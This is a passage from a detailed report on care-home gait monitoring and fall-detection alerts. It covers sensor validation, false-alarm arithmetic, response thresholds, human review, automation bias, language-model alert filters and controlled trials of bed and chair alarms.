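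A high correlation means that two instruments' readings rise and fall together, but the readings can still disagree. In Botros's study, cadence readings correlated at 0.95 with the walkway's but differed from them by 8.5 steps a minute on average. Single's LiDAR underestimated stride length by 2.2 cm. The team suggest that measuring at the shin instead of the foot might explain this, but the same scanners measured step length almost exactly, so a difference in calculation seems more likely. A constant error like this matters little when the software compares a resident's readings with her own earlier ones, provided nobody moves the sensor.

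Step width was measured much less accurately, with a correlation of only 0.62 in Yoon's study. This matters because people with dementia often have trouble with sideways balance. These studies did not include variability among the measures they compared.

The participants were healthy and mostly young. Single's averaged 34 years old, Botros's were all under 47, and Yoon's were four men aged 30 to 45. Botros's team asked people to take 30 cm steps, and the slowest walks were about 40 cm/s, but a healthy person taking short steps to a metronome is a poor substitute for a frail one. None of the participants needed a walking frame, whose legs the software could mistake for extra shins. The two Swiss studies came from the same research group and used the same flat, so they are not fully independent.

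### The view from the ceiling

These results do not validate a ceiling unit, which detects mainly the head and shoulders. The eight-by-eight LiDAR sensor described earlier covers a width of about 66 cm at head height. The head of a person walking at 107 cm/s would cross that width in 0.6 seconds, about half the time of one stride. The sensor could roughly estimate walking speed from head movement, but it could not measure a stride.

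*Gait changes over time in hospitalized older adults with advanced dementia* comes closest to a test of a ceiling sensor. It describes a Microsoft Kinect, a depth camera, on a hallway ceiling in a dementia unit at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute. Earlier tests of that camera model gave reliability coefficients above 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Kinect produces a far more detailed picture than an eight-by-eight grid, and a hallway gives people room for several strides. The study excluded anyone who used a walking aid, which would rule out many care-home residents.

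A supplier that offers gait measurement from a ceiling unit should be able to show how the unit's measurements compare with those from a walkway, in a test with the unit at its normal height and older people who walk slowly. Without that comparison, it would be safer to treat the output as a rough estimate of walking speed.

### Averaging walks, and whose walks they are

Repeated measurement can make up for a fairly inaccurate sensor. Suppose that each measured walk has an independent error of 5 cm/s, close to what Botros's team found. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of walks, so for ten walks it is:

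5 ÷ √10 ≈ 1.6 cm/s

The software detects a change by comparing two averages, both of which contain errors. With ten walks in each average, the error of the difference is 1.6 × √2, or about 2.2 cm/s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a resident whose walking has not changed would appear to slow by 5 cm/s or more in about 1.3% of comparisons. A home that compared 40 residents once a week would get one false alert about every two weeks. If the alert threshold were 2.5 cm/s, about 13% of comparisons would cause a false alert, or about five a week. With 100 walks in each average, measurement error would almost never cause a false alert at either threshold.

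Everyday walking speeds also vary. Botros and colleagues cite research showing that they cluster into two groups, one for slow, short walks and one for faster walks, and that speeds measured in a clinic match neither group well. A fair comparison would use the same route each time, such as from the bed to the bathroom.

The calculation also assumes that every walk belongs to the resident. Suppose that she walks at 50 cm/s and that one walk in ten is really a care assistant at 110 cm/s. The average becomes:

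(9 × 50 + 110) ÷ 10 = 56 cm/s

If one walk in ten belongs to somebody else, the average speed will be about 6 cm/s too high, and more data will not reduce the error, even with 1,000 walks.

Changes in who visits are a bigger problem. If the daughter who usually causes those extra walks goes on holiday, the recorded speed drops from 56 to 50 cm/s, and the nurse receives an alert about a resident who is walking as well as ever. Conversely, when a resident becomes ill and slows down, staff come in more often, and their brisk walks can hide the decline.

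Using the median instead of the mean would help when only a few walks are wrong, but not in a room where staff do most of the walking. The Swiss systems could follow only one person, and Botros's team say that couples and visitors must be excluded. Yoon's software kept track of a chosen person while two others crossed the room, although legs disappeared from view for about half a second at a time. But tracking a person does not establish who they are. The Toronto unit solved this with radio tags, and the camera switched on when a patient wearing one passed an antenna. Residents then have to wear a tag, however, and having nothing to wear is one of the main attractions of a ceiling sensor.

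### Slowing down before a fall

Several studies have found that people slow down before they fall, though the studies differ on how strong the link is. *When Will My Patient Fall?* used home sensors to compare 55 older people who later fell with 70 who did not. The two groups had similar results in clinical tests at the start, but the median daily walking speed of those who fell declined over the three months before the fall.

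The most dramatic figures come from the University of Missouri, which has installed sensors in retirement housing for many years. *Using Embedded Sensors in Independent Living to Predict Gait Changes and Falls* analysed Kinect recordings of 23 residents, 13 of whom had 69 falls between them. After a cumulative change in speed of 2.54 cm/s (an inch per second), the odds of a fall within three weeks were 4.22 times as high as after no change. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reported the result more strikingly, as an 86.3% probability of a fall within three weeks after a decline of 5 cm/s.

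The 86.3% figure applies only to people who fall as often as those in the study. If the odds rise by the same factor with every 2.54 cm/s, a decline of 5 cm/s multiplies them by about 17. Dividing the odds implied by 86.3% by 17 gives a resident whose speed had not changed a 27% chance of falling within three weeks. At the usual community rate of 0.65 falls a year, that chance is less than 4%, and multiplying those lower odds by 17 gives a probability of about 39%. This would still be very useful to know, but the estimate rests on 13 people who fell, several times each on average.

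A much larger study found a weaker link. *Change in gait speed and fall risk among community-dwelling older adults* followed 2,776 people, whose gait speed was measured once a year and who reported falls every six months. Those who had slowed over 12 months had a 13% higher risk of falling in the next six months, and a 44% higher risk of falling more than once. Annual measurements would miss a decline that began three weeks before a fall, so both results could be right. Still, the larger study is a good reason to doubt that slowing usually means an imminent fall.

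### The Missouri health alerts

The Missouri team also tested whether nurses could use this kind of information. Their randomised trial covered 171 residents of 13 assisted-living communities, where people live in their own flats and staff help with daily care. Half had sensors for about a year. A gait sensor measured their walking, motion sensors recorded their activity, and a sensor under the mattress recorded pulse, breathing and restlessness.

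*Sensors Aid in Detection, Intervention of Illness/Decline in Assisted Living Residents* (2017), a press release from AMDA, an American society for long-term care medicine, reports that nurses received email alerts each morning about changes over the previous 24 hours, in simple wording such as "increase in bed restlessness during the night". Fall alerts arrived immediately.

Residents without sensors declined faster. Their walking speed dropped by 7.3 cm/s, more than the 5 cm/s that the researchers considered the smallest clinically important change. Health care costs did not differ between the groups.

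This trial is the best evidence that slow-change alerts can help, because the sensors were assigned at random. But it tested the gait sensor together with other monitoring, so the benefit cannot be credited to the gait sensor. For example, an alert about restless sleep could have led a nurse to find an infection before the resident's walking changed. The main gains were also in how well people walked, which does not show that they fell less.

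*TRANSLATING RESEARCH TO PRACTICE* (Lane, Rantz and Skubic, 2019), a later Missouri study, did report fewer falls. It compared 386 residents of six assisted-living settings that had sensors with 482 residents of settings still waiting for them. It also reported that residents in the homes with sensors had fewer hospital stays and medication changes, and remained there 1.98 years longer. The study did not assign homes at random, and nearly two extra years is such a large difference that the two groups of homes may well have differed from the start. The abstract gives test statistics for falls but no rates, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

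The study is more informative about the work involved. The researchers had to retrain staff, phone them to explain what alerts meant, and hold them accountable for responding. A home that buys the sensors without that support shouldn't expect the same results.

### Fall-prediction models

A prediction model combines gait with other information, such as age and medication, to estimate who will fall. Adeli and colleagues (2023) built one for an 18-bed Canadian dementia unit, using a Kinect and radio tags. Of the 54 patients, 25 fell. Khanna and colleagues report that the model correctly identified 73% of those who would fall within four weeks and 73% of those who would not. Its AUROC was 0.76, which means it had a 76% chance of giving a higher score to someone who would fall than to someone who wouldn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

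Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, list the model's inputs as cadence, an estimate of balance while walking, gait scores, antipsychotic drugs and a standard fall-risk questionnaire. The model did noticeably worse without the gait data, which suggests that the camera provided information missing from the staff's records.

In a home with 40 residents and the average rate of 1.7 falls per resident a year, about five residents would fall in the next four weeks. Such a model would flag 13 residents, including about four of the five who would fall, and miss the other one. Staff could manage 13 medication reviews, but 13 residents are far too many to supervise one to one. These estimates hold only if the model works as well in an ordinary care home as in the unit where the researchers built it.

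That assumption is the main weakness of the field. Lee's systematic review found 13 prediction models for hospitals and care homes, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.96. Few had been tested on people from a different place (external validation). The table shows seven of the 13 models, from the smallest study to the largest.

| Setting | People | Main information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German long-term care | 22 | Variability in walking | 0.89–0.96 |
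| Canadian hospital, dementia patients | 51 | Earlier falls, balance while walking | 0.80 |
| Canadian dementia unit (Adeli) | 54 | Gait, antipsychotics, risk questionnaire | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospital | 304 | Age, height, weight, walking speed | 0.80 |
| Chinese long-term care | 864 | Balance, grip strength, fatigue, earlier falls, illnesses | 0.75 |
| Taiwanese hospital | 1,101 | Daily abilities, age, blood pressure, pressure-sore risk | 0.73 |
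| US long-term care | 3,985 | Age, medication, earlier falls, mobility | 0.67 |

Scores tend to be lower in larger studies. A model trained on 22 people can learn their peculiarities and then fail on anyone else. The smaller studies also measured gait more directly, which may partly explain their higher scores. Only a test on new residents can distinguish between these explanations.

A single score also may not show how many falls a model misses and how many false alarms it raises at its chosen threshold. The Taiwanese model identified 91% of patients who fell, but flagged about three quarters of those who did not. A French hospital model flagged only 6% of patients who did not fall, but missed 70% of those who did.

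Some useful predictors do not require a view of the legs. Khanna's review includes a German study of 77 people with dementia who wore a motion sensor on the chest. A history of falls, combined with walks that lasted less than 15 seconds on average, predicted falls over three months about as well as Adeli's model did over four weeks. A ceiling sensor could also time walks, but only until the resident left the room.

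An accurate prediction can prevent a fall only if someone acts on it. Lee's team found few studies that explained how a risk score should lead to a medication review, physiotherapy or closer supervision. Adeli's team analysed their data retrospectively, so their study could not show whether a nurse who saw the predictions would have prevented any falls.

### Answering a gait alert

Suppose the system had reported, two weeks before the woman in the earlier example slid off her bed, that her average walking speed had dropped from 52 to 44 cm/s. That alert would have called for an assessment, normally that day or the next, rather than the immediate visit a fall alert needs.

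The first thing to check is whether the change is real. A nurse or care assistant can watch her walk to the bathroom, ask whether anyone has moved the sensor or the furniture, and find out whether a regular visitor has been away. If she is walking more slowly, the likely causes are familiar ones:

- **Infection:** a cough, a fever, or pain when passing urine. Confusion that is new or worse also needs prompt medical attention.
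- **Drugs:** anything started or increased in the past few weeks, especially sedatives, antipsychotics and blood-pressure tablets, which can cause drowsiness or dizziness on standing.
- **Pain:** a sore hip, knee or foot, which a resident with dementia may not be able to describe.
- **Footwear:** loose slippers, worn soles or shoes that no longer fit over swollen feet.

Care homes already have procedures that a gait alert could feed into. *Pilot cluster randomised trial of an evidence-based intervention* describes one that researchers piloted in English nursing homes. Staff used a "Stop and Watch" form to note early changes in a resident, followed a set pathway for infections, heart failure or dehydration, and used a structured message to report the problem to a doctor. A drop in walking speed could be another reason to fill in the form.

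The sensor cannot distinguish between these causes. A doctor on the Missouri project told *Today's Geriatric Medicine* that the team used the technology only to let clinicians know that something had changed, not to diagnose. Increased walking can matter too, and a system that reports only slowing would miss it. Bowen, Rowe and colleagues (2019), in *A research proposal testing a new model of ambulation activity*, link excessive or repetitive walking in residents with dementia to falls, urinary infections and delirium.

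Many alerts about slow changes will not be useful. *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* reports how Swiss nurses judged 608 alerts about changes in daily behaviour, such as time in bed or trips to the toilet. They considered 55% clinically irrelevant, about 7% technical errors and 22.5% directly useful, while 15.5% needed a call or visit. These were not gait alerts, but they came from the same kind of comparison with the previous two weeks. This proportion of irrelevant alerts is tolerable if a nurse can review them together at a convenient time, but not if each one interrupts care such as a resident's bath.

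It therefore makes sense to collect slow-change alerts into a daily list for one named nurse. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* describes an American project with older people on low incomes, in which the system held night and weekend alerts until working hours. PALTmed describes nurses who check breathing data from 184 US nursing facilities once or twice a day and compare any unusual reading with the resident's record. That system uses a three-day comparison for gradual changes and a four-hour comparison for sudden ones.

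A resident who suddenly drags one leg or cannot put weight on it may have had a stroke or broken a hip, and needs urgent help regardless of her two-week average walking speed. If a resident feels too ill to get up, the system has no new walks to measure, so her average may not change. The software should therefore report a lack of walking as a change, and staff should check on a resident who has stayed in bed even if they have received no alert.

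## What an alert tells a caregiver: base rates and decision theory

A caregiver has to decide how to respond to a fall alert within a minute or so, usually while already helping another resident, whereas a gait alert can wait until a nurse has time to read it. Even with a good sensor, most fall alerts may be false, because falls are rare and residents move about all day.

### Counting true and false alerts

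Take a home with 40 monitored rooms. At the average rate of 1.7 falls per resident a year, it has 68 falls. A system with 90% sensitivity detects about 61 of them and misses about seven. Suppose it also raises 0.1 false alarms per room per day, or one per room every ten days. Over a year that makes:

40 × 0.1 × 365 = 1,460 false alerts

The positive predictive value is therefore:

61 ÷ (61 + 1,460) ≈ 4%

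Staff would receive about four alerts a day, but only about one every six days would be for a real fall. If the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.01, there would be 146 false alerts a year and about 30% of alerts would be real. Perfect sensitivity with the original false-alarm rate would raise the share of real alerts only from 4.0% to 4.5%. For half the alerts to be real, each room could average only one false alarm every eight months.

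A home can also pay for a remote reviewer. Suppose the reviewer passes on 95% of true alerts and 10% of false ones.

| Arrangement | True alerts reaching staff | False alerts reaching staff | Share real | Falls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 false alarms per room per day | 61 | 1,460 | 4% | 7 |
| 0.01 false alarms per room per day | 61 | 146 | 30% | 7 |
| 0.1, with a reviewer | 58 | 146 | 28% | 10 |
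| 0.01, with a reviewer | 58 | 15 | 80% | 10 |

The reviewer makes the first system's alerts about as reliable as the second's and saves staff 1,314 unnecessary visits a year, but three more residents get no response when they fall.

These figures assume that every fall happens in view of a sensor. In the English records described earlier, only 52% of falls happened in bedrooms. A bedroom-only system would detect about 32 of the 68 falls, and only 2% of its alerts would be real. But residents in Bayen's dementia homes fell so often that about 16% of the same device's alerts there would be real.

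### False-alarm rates in practice

A rate of 0.1 false alarms per room per day would be better than several published systems have achieved. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, nine residents of a Canadian care home wore motion sensors for a total of 214 hours. The system detected the one fall that occurred and raised ten false alarms, or about 1.1 per person per day. Five young adults in the same study wore the sensors for nearly 29 hours with no false alarms.

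The predictive value of 9%, or one real alert in 11, is misleadingly high because one fall in nine days of recording is far more than usual. At the average rate of falls, with the same number of false alarms, about 0.4% of alerts would be real.

The infrared system in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor* raised about 100 false alerts per hour during activities other than lying down. The software confirmed a lying posture after only a fifth of a second. It also flagged every period of lying that lasted 20 seconds or more, so a longer wait should remove many of the false alerts with little loss of detection.

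A short test without false alarms is only weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. The language model that Junca and Junca tested raised none in 76 hours of ordinary life, but the 95% upper limit on its rate was still 1.2 a day, 12 times the 0.1 a day in the example. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1, they would have needed about 37 days without a false alarm. A home with 40 sensors records that much in less than a day, so a week's trial across all its rooms would give a useful estimate.

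### When to go

Let *p* be the probability that the alert is a real fall, *B* the benefit of reaching the person now, and *C* the cost of the visit. Going brings an expected gain of *p* × *B* and costs *C*, whether or not anyone has fallen. The caregiver should therefore go if:

*p* × *B* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *B*

*B* is how much better it is to reach the person now than when somebody would otherwise have found her. It is large just after a night round and small five minutes before the next one. Nobody has measured it well, because there is so little evidence on how an extra half-hour on the floor affects a person.

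Staff can still choose a threshold by asking how many wasted visits they would accept to find one person on the floor. If the answer is 49, the threshold is one in 50, or 2%. An alert with a 4% chance of being real is above that threshold, so it is worth a visit even though 24 out of 25 such alerts are false. Four visits a day at five minutes each take about 20 minutes of staff time across the whole home, which most homes could probably spare.

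The calculation changes when the caregiver has to leave somebody. Suppose she is helping a frail man to stand up from the toilet. If she leaves him, there is a 3% chance that he will fall. A new fall is worse than a delay in reaching someone who has already fallen, so count its harm as twice *B*. The cost of going is now:

0.02*B* for the visit + 0.03 × 2*B* for the risk to him = 0.08*B*

The threshold rises from 2% to 8%. A 4% alert no longer justifies leaving him, but a 30% alert does, if the only choices are to go now or not at all.

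Usually she can also sit him down safely and go two minutes later. If the benefit of reaching the fallen person falls evenly to zero over an hour, a two-minute delay loses about 0.03*B*, even if the fall is certain. That is less than the 0.06*B* risk of leaving him. On these numbers, she should seat him before going, or send a colleague at once if there is one. She should leave immediately only if a short delay would do much more harm than this, for example if she can hear the person choking.

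The example also shows why a low false-alarm rate matters most on a short-staffed night. When staff are free, they should answer both the 4% and the 30% alert, so the better system only saves them some walking. But when each visit takes them away from someone else, the right response can differ between the two alerts.

### What the caregiver knows about the resident

The 4% is an average over 40 rooms, and a caregiver often knows more about a particular resident. Suppose one resident kneels by his bed every evening to pray and sets off a false alert each time. If he falls as often as the average resident, an alert from his room has about a 0.4% chance of being real, well below the 2% threshold. Another resident has been falling once a month and sets off a false alert once in 50 days. An alert from her room has about a 60% chance of being real.

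If staff get into the habit of ignoring the praying man's alerts, they will also ignore the one that follows a real fall. A better response is to change the sensor's settings at the hour he prays, or to speak to him over an intercom. Using the intercom takes much less staff time than a visit, so it is justified at a much lower probability of a fall.

What a caregiver hears can matter as much as what she knows. Suppose nearby staff hear a thud in half of real falls and in 2% of false alerts. A thud then multiplies the odds of a fall by 25 and raises the probability from 4% to about 51%, which is a good reason to hurry. Hearing nothing lowers it only to about 2%, because so many falls are quiet, so silence is a poor reason to stay away. The woman who slid off her bed at five in the morning, for example, would probably have made very little noise.

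What a caregiver knows about the resident can also change *B*. An hour's delay after a blow to the head is more dangerous for a man who takes blood thinners. A woman with severe dementia may not be able to call for help, so the alert may be the only sign that she has fallen. The threshold should be lower for such residents, even if they cause more false alerts than others do.

More information helps a caregiver decide whether to check on a resident only if it moves the probability of a fall across her threshold for going. If she is free and would go at anything above 2%, she should go whether the chance is 10% or 40%. Working out which it is may leave the resident on the floor for longer.

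### Four places for human judgement

"Human in the loop" can describe several different jobs, and the people who do them catch different errors.

| Where the person stands | Errors they can catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds, before any alert | Settings that cause too many false alerts or missed falls | Mistakes about individual events |
| Confirming an alert before dispatch | False alerts | Falls without an alert; real falls dismissed by mistake |
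| Judging at the bedside | False alerts; injuries that no sensor shows | Falls without an alert; the visit has already cost time |
| Reviewing afterwards | Repeated faults; missed falls, if somebody reports them | Harm already done |

In the worked example, seven falls a year trigger no alert, so even a careful reviewer and caregiver cannot catch them by responding to alerts. The person who sets the alert threshold can lower it to miss fewer falls, but this also causes more false alarms.

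Suppose that a more sensitive setting raises detection from 90% to 95% and triples the false-alarm rate to 0.3. The home would detect 3.4 more falls a year and receive 2,920 more false alerts, or about 860 extra visits for each extra fall detected. Overall, 1.5% of alerts would still be real, but only about 0.1% of the extra alerts would be. A manager who looks only at the overall figure will tend to choose too sensitive a setting.

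Developers make such choices too, often without a caregiver present. Li and colleagues required their software to be at least 50% confident that it had found a person and more than 95% confident that the person had fallen. Setting those thresholds means judging how many wasted visits are acceptable to avoid one missed fall, and the right answer differs between a staffed home and the flat of someone whose daughter lives an hour away.

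A bedside visit gives the most information, but it can also mislead. If a resident has already climbed back into bed, the caregiver may find her lying comfortably and wrongly record the alert as a false alarm. The head injury described earlier, which staff discovered only on video, shows how that could happen. It is worth asking the resident what happened and looking for bruises before concluding that the sensor was wrong.

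Reviewers will afterwards need the home's own count of falls as well as the list of alerts, though some falls will be missing from both.

### What the person does in a thermal system from Nottingham

*Privacy-preserving, thermal vision with human in the loop fall detection alert system* (Naser, Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines a low-resolution thermal array with a neural network that classifies sequences of movement, and relies on a person to confirm falls. According to *Privacy-preserving Human Behaviour Monitoring Through Thermal Vision* (Naser, 2022), the doctoral thesis behind the system, the person does this on a mobile screen before the system reports the fall to central support.

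The aim was to avoid wasting emergency resources, for example by sending ambulances to false alarms. The person can therefore remove false alerts but cannot add falls the network missed.

Naser refers to this person in the introduction only as the human user, which leaves open whether it is the resident or a relative. The difference matters because an unconscious resident, who is among those at greatest risk, cannot confirm anything, and a resident who can reach her phone and answer it may not need a fall detector. Any system of this kind should treat silence as a reason to send help, at least after a short wait, instead of blocking the alert until somebody presses a "confirm" button.

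Naser and colleagues report 99.7% accuracy in distinguishing falls from everyday activities. That figure measures the software's performance, not that of the person who confirms its output. Software this accurate could still produce many false alerts in daily life. If each resident made 100 movements a day that the software had to classify, and it misclassified 0.3% of them as falls, 40 rooms would produce 12 false alerts a day. Only about 1.4% of alerts would be real.

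### Language models as filters

Since 2025, researchers have also tried using a language model for part of the filtering. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, tested one on lunchtime video of 28 residents and four nurses, recorded over seven days in three dining rooms at a specialist dementia care home in Japan.

The software tracks people's joints and predicts when a resident is about to do something risky, such as stand up alone. Fixed rules then discard alerts where the movement is slow, where the resident is fully dependent and has an attendant beside them, or where no nurse could arrive in time. They also delay less urgent alerts. GPT-4 receives a short description of each remaining case, assigns it a priority and chooses a nurse. If that nurse does not acknowledge the alert, it goes to the next nurse.

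The main result was that the average nurse received 27.5% as many alerts as when the system notified everyone. But with four nurses, sending every alert to just one of them would reduce the average load to 25% without a language model or any filtering.

The accuracy figures have a similar problem. The full system scored 98%, against 21% for notifying everyone, but the scoring depended on whether each alert went to the right nurse, so a method that notified all four would score badly. A fairer comparison is with a version that used only rules, which scored 78%. The 20-point difference suggests that GPT-4 was better at choosing the right nurse. The study did not include any falls, so these results don't show how well the system would handle them.

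The distance rule is the most worrying part. A nurse who cannot arrive before a resident stands up may be too late to prevent a fall, but she could still help him off the floor, so under the response rule the alert keeps much of its benefit. The system logs discarded alerts for later analysis, which could reveal such cases, but only after they had happened.

Junca and Junca used a language model differently, to judge thermal clips that a simpler detector had selected. The cautious sentence in its instructions that made it miss staged falls in a bedroom also made it miss falls in the public laboratory recordings. Removing the sentence raised the share of falls recognised from 69% to 83% for the two people whose recordings had not been used to develop the instructions. The developers had written the sentence for one low camera behind a bed, but the model applied it to cameras in quite different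 positions.

If a filter passed only 69% of true alerts in the 40-room example, the number of missed falls would rise from seven to about 26 a year, or to about 17 if it passed 83%. A home might accept the extra missed falls if the alternative were hundreds of false alerts a day, but it should know about them when it decides whether to use the filter.

The model also outputs an explanation with each verdict, which can help a human reviewer. When it reported a fall, the explanation gave the right moment to within a second in 99% of cases, so a reviewer could check the clip quickly. In the laboratory, the model dismissed 34 falls because the person had gone out of view, but in 28 of those the explanation first described a collapse or sudden drop. A reviewer would discover this only by reading the explanations for rejected clips, which a system meant to reduce workload will normally hide.

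Three other results matter to anyone who buys such a filter:

- The same instructions produced different sensitivities in three successive versions of the model: 86%, 80% and 69%. An automatic update could make a system miss more falls without anybody in the home changing a setting.
- When the researchers sent identical requests twice, about 4% of the verdicts on laboratory clips changed.
- The model flagged none of the 22 home clips that began with a person already on the floor after a fall, including clips from a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. Its instructions asked about a collapse and not about somebody lying there.

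The last of these is easy to address by also asking whether anyone is on the floor now. Speed may be harder to guarantee. During the study, the median review of a home clip took 21 seconds, and one in ten took more than 74 seconds. At times the cloud service took minutes or did not respond. An alert should go to a caregiver automatically if the filter has not responded within a set time.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

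Experiments suggest that caregivers do not answer every alert that deserves a response, although the calculations so far have assumed they do. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were real, so when a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. Most of the other students answered all of the alarms or none.

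Matching is a poor strategy because caregivers should answer every alarm if the alarms look alike and the chance that each is real exceeds the threshold. Caregivers who matched at 4% would respond to only two or three of the 61 falls that the system detected. This estimate extrapolates far below the range in the experiment, and the students had no reason to imagine someone lying on a floor. Still, it shows how almost all falls could go unanswered even when a sensor detects 90% of them.

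Evidence from real care is harder to interpret. Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which monitors raised 5,070 alarms (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, 2015). On the ordinary ward, 99% of the clinical alarms needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient's monitor had raised more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

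This pattern is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study was observational, and a busy shift could cause both more alarms and slower responses. The study setting also had about 24 alarms an hour, while the 40-room home has four a day. That number is unlikely to wear down the home's staff. The greater risk is that they learn from experience that an alert almost never means a fall.

Automation bias can cause the opposite error, trusting the system too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

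The first of those errors is the main concern in a care home. A night worker with a fall detector may take a quiet phone to mean that everyone is safe, and so listen at doors and look in less often than she would without one, although the system misses seven falls a year. The experiment used students watching gauges, so the effect may well be larger or smaller in care, but the situation is similar.

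A second person may not solve this. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared pairs with people working alone in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid had not reported and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported events.

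### Does adding a person make the system safe?

Whether a human check is a safeguard, as suppliers and regulators often treat it, depends on what the person checking can do and on what everyone else stops doing once the check is in place.

A remote reviewer sees one real fall in about 25 alerts. If months of false alerts made the reviewer less attentive, so that they passed on 70% of true alerts instead of 95%, staff would hear about 43 of the 68 falls. The home would then miss 25 falls a year, compared with seven if it had no reviewer. A manager can test the reviewer's attention by occasionally sending them a recording of a staged fall.

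For caregivers, the main danger is that the system replaces other checks. Suppose nobody who falls can call for help. Without a detector, staff make rounds every two hours and find each fallen resident after an hour on average. With a detector, they take five minutes to reach a resident whose alert they answer.

| Arrangement | Total time on the floor per year |
|---|---|
| No detector, rounds every two hours | 68 hours |
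| Detector, all alerts answered, rounds continue | 12 hours |
| Detector, all alerts answered, rounds stop | 32 hours |
| Detector, half the alerts answered, rounds stop | 152 hours |

In the last two rows, a resident whose fall goes unanswered waits an average of four hours to be found. The detector is a great improvement if staff answer the alerts and keep up the rounds. If they do neither reliably, residents spend more than twice as long on the floor as they did without it, even though the sensor is just as accurate and a human is in the loop throughout.

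These numbers are invented, and frequent rounds have drawbacks, such as waking people. But the example suggests that after installation a home should monitor how many alerts staff answer, how long they take, and whether they have let night checks lapse.

### A chain of responders at home

In a private home, usually nobody makes rounds, and the caregiver may be asleep several streets away, so responding to an alert can take time. 林 and 乐 (2026), in *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界*, describe Mrs Li, an older woman in Wuxi, China, who had a radar monitor for sleep and vital signs. At 1:10 one morning in February 2026, the monitor raised an alert because she had left her bed.

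A customer-service worker responded within three seconds, saw that nobody was near the device, and phoned Mrs Li three times and got no answer. At 1:15 the worker called her family, who set off for her home. At 1:26 they reported that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The service called an ambulance at 1:29, 19 minutes after the alert.

The radar had detected only an empty bed, and the people in the chain inferred a possible fall. Leaving bed at night is weak evidence of a fall, because most people who do so are going to the toilet. Suppose that one such trip in 500 ends in a fall, and that three calls go unanswered after 90% of falls but only 5% of safe trips. Three unanswered calls would then raise the probability of a fall from 0.2% to about 3.5%. The worker was right to call the family even at that probability, because a person who lives alone might otherwise lie there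 until the next visitor came, and the benefit of going to check is large enough to justify waking the family.

Of the 19 minutes, five went on trying to reach Mrs Li, 11 on the family's journey and search, and three on arranging the ambulance. Almost none of the time came from the technology, so a neighbour with a key might have saved more of it than a faster sensor. The worker could also have phoned the family after the first unanswered call, but that practice would wake them more often when nothing was wrong.

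The article names no source for the account, and a company is more likely to publicise a rescue than a failure. It is also unclear when Mrs Li fell, so the 19 minutes do not measure her time on the floor.

Home services face the same trade-off between false alerts and delay as care homes. 林 and 乐 also report on a scheme in Guangzhou that flags unusual water and electricity use. Older people who travel or go into hospital set off false alerts, which take up local workers' time. The city sends the result of every check back to the utility companies so they can improve their models.

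In Hefei, more than 600 homes of older people living alone have devices such as door sensors and smoke detectors. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that family members, community workers and officials handle about a dozen alerts a day. That is 0.02 per home, a fifth of the rate in the 40-room example. The rate is low partly because the door sensor raises an alert only after 24 hours without activity, so someone who fell just after closing the front door could lie there for a whole day.

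## Controlled trials of alerts to staff

A care home's fall count can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to its sensors. If the resident in Bayen's study who fell 49 times had moved out, the home's count would have dropped whatever system it had installed. To find out whether alerts reduce falls or injuries, researchers need to compare people with alerts to similar people without them over the same period.

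Most of the controlled trials took place in hospitals and tested alarms that sound when a patient gets up, rather than detectors that recognise a fall. Shorr and colleagues (2012) tested bed alarms in an American hospital. *REFINE (REducing Falls in In-patieNt Elderly)* (Sahota, Drummond and colleagues, 2013) tested bed and chair sensors in Nottingham, and Visvanathan, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2022) tested a wearable sensor called AmbIGeM in Australia. There is less evidence from nursing homes. *Effects of a mobility monitoring system on the cost of care* (Stark, Tietz and colleagues, 2017) describes a small Swiss trial, and Lee and colleagues summarise a comparison by Holmes and colleagues in an American dementia unit.

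| Trial | Setting and people | Sensor | Who received the alert | Effect on falls (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorr and colleagues | 27,672 patients in 16 hospital units; units assigned at random | Pressure pads | Staff near the room and at the nursing station | Ratio 1.09 (0.85 to 1.53) |
| Sahota and colleagues | 1,839 patients on three hospital wards; patients assigned at random | Pressure pads on bed and chair | Nursing aides where possible, by pager | Ratio 0.90 (0.66 to 1.22) |
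| Visvanathan and colleagues | 3,239 patients on three hospital wards, which switched to the sensors at different times | Wearable motion sensor | Clinicians, on handheld devices | No overall effect |
| Stark and colleagues | 44 residents of three nursing homes; wards assigned at random | In-bed movement monitor | Nurses | None reported |
| Holmes and colleagues | 108 residents with dementia; quasi-experimental (groups not chosen at random) | Monitoring sensors | Unit staff | 1.6 fewer falls a month (p = 0.017) |

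A ratio below 1 means fewer falls with the sensors. The 95% confidence interval (CI) is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes 1, the sensors may have had no effect.

### Alarms on hospital wards

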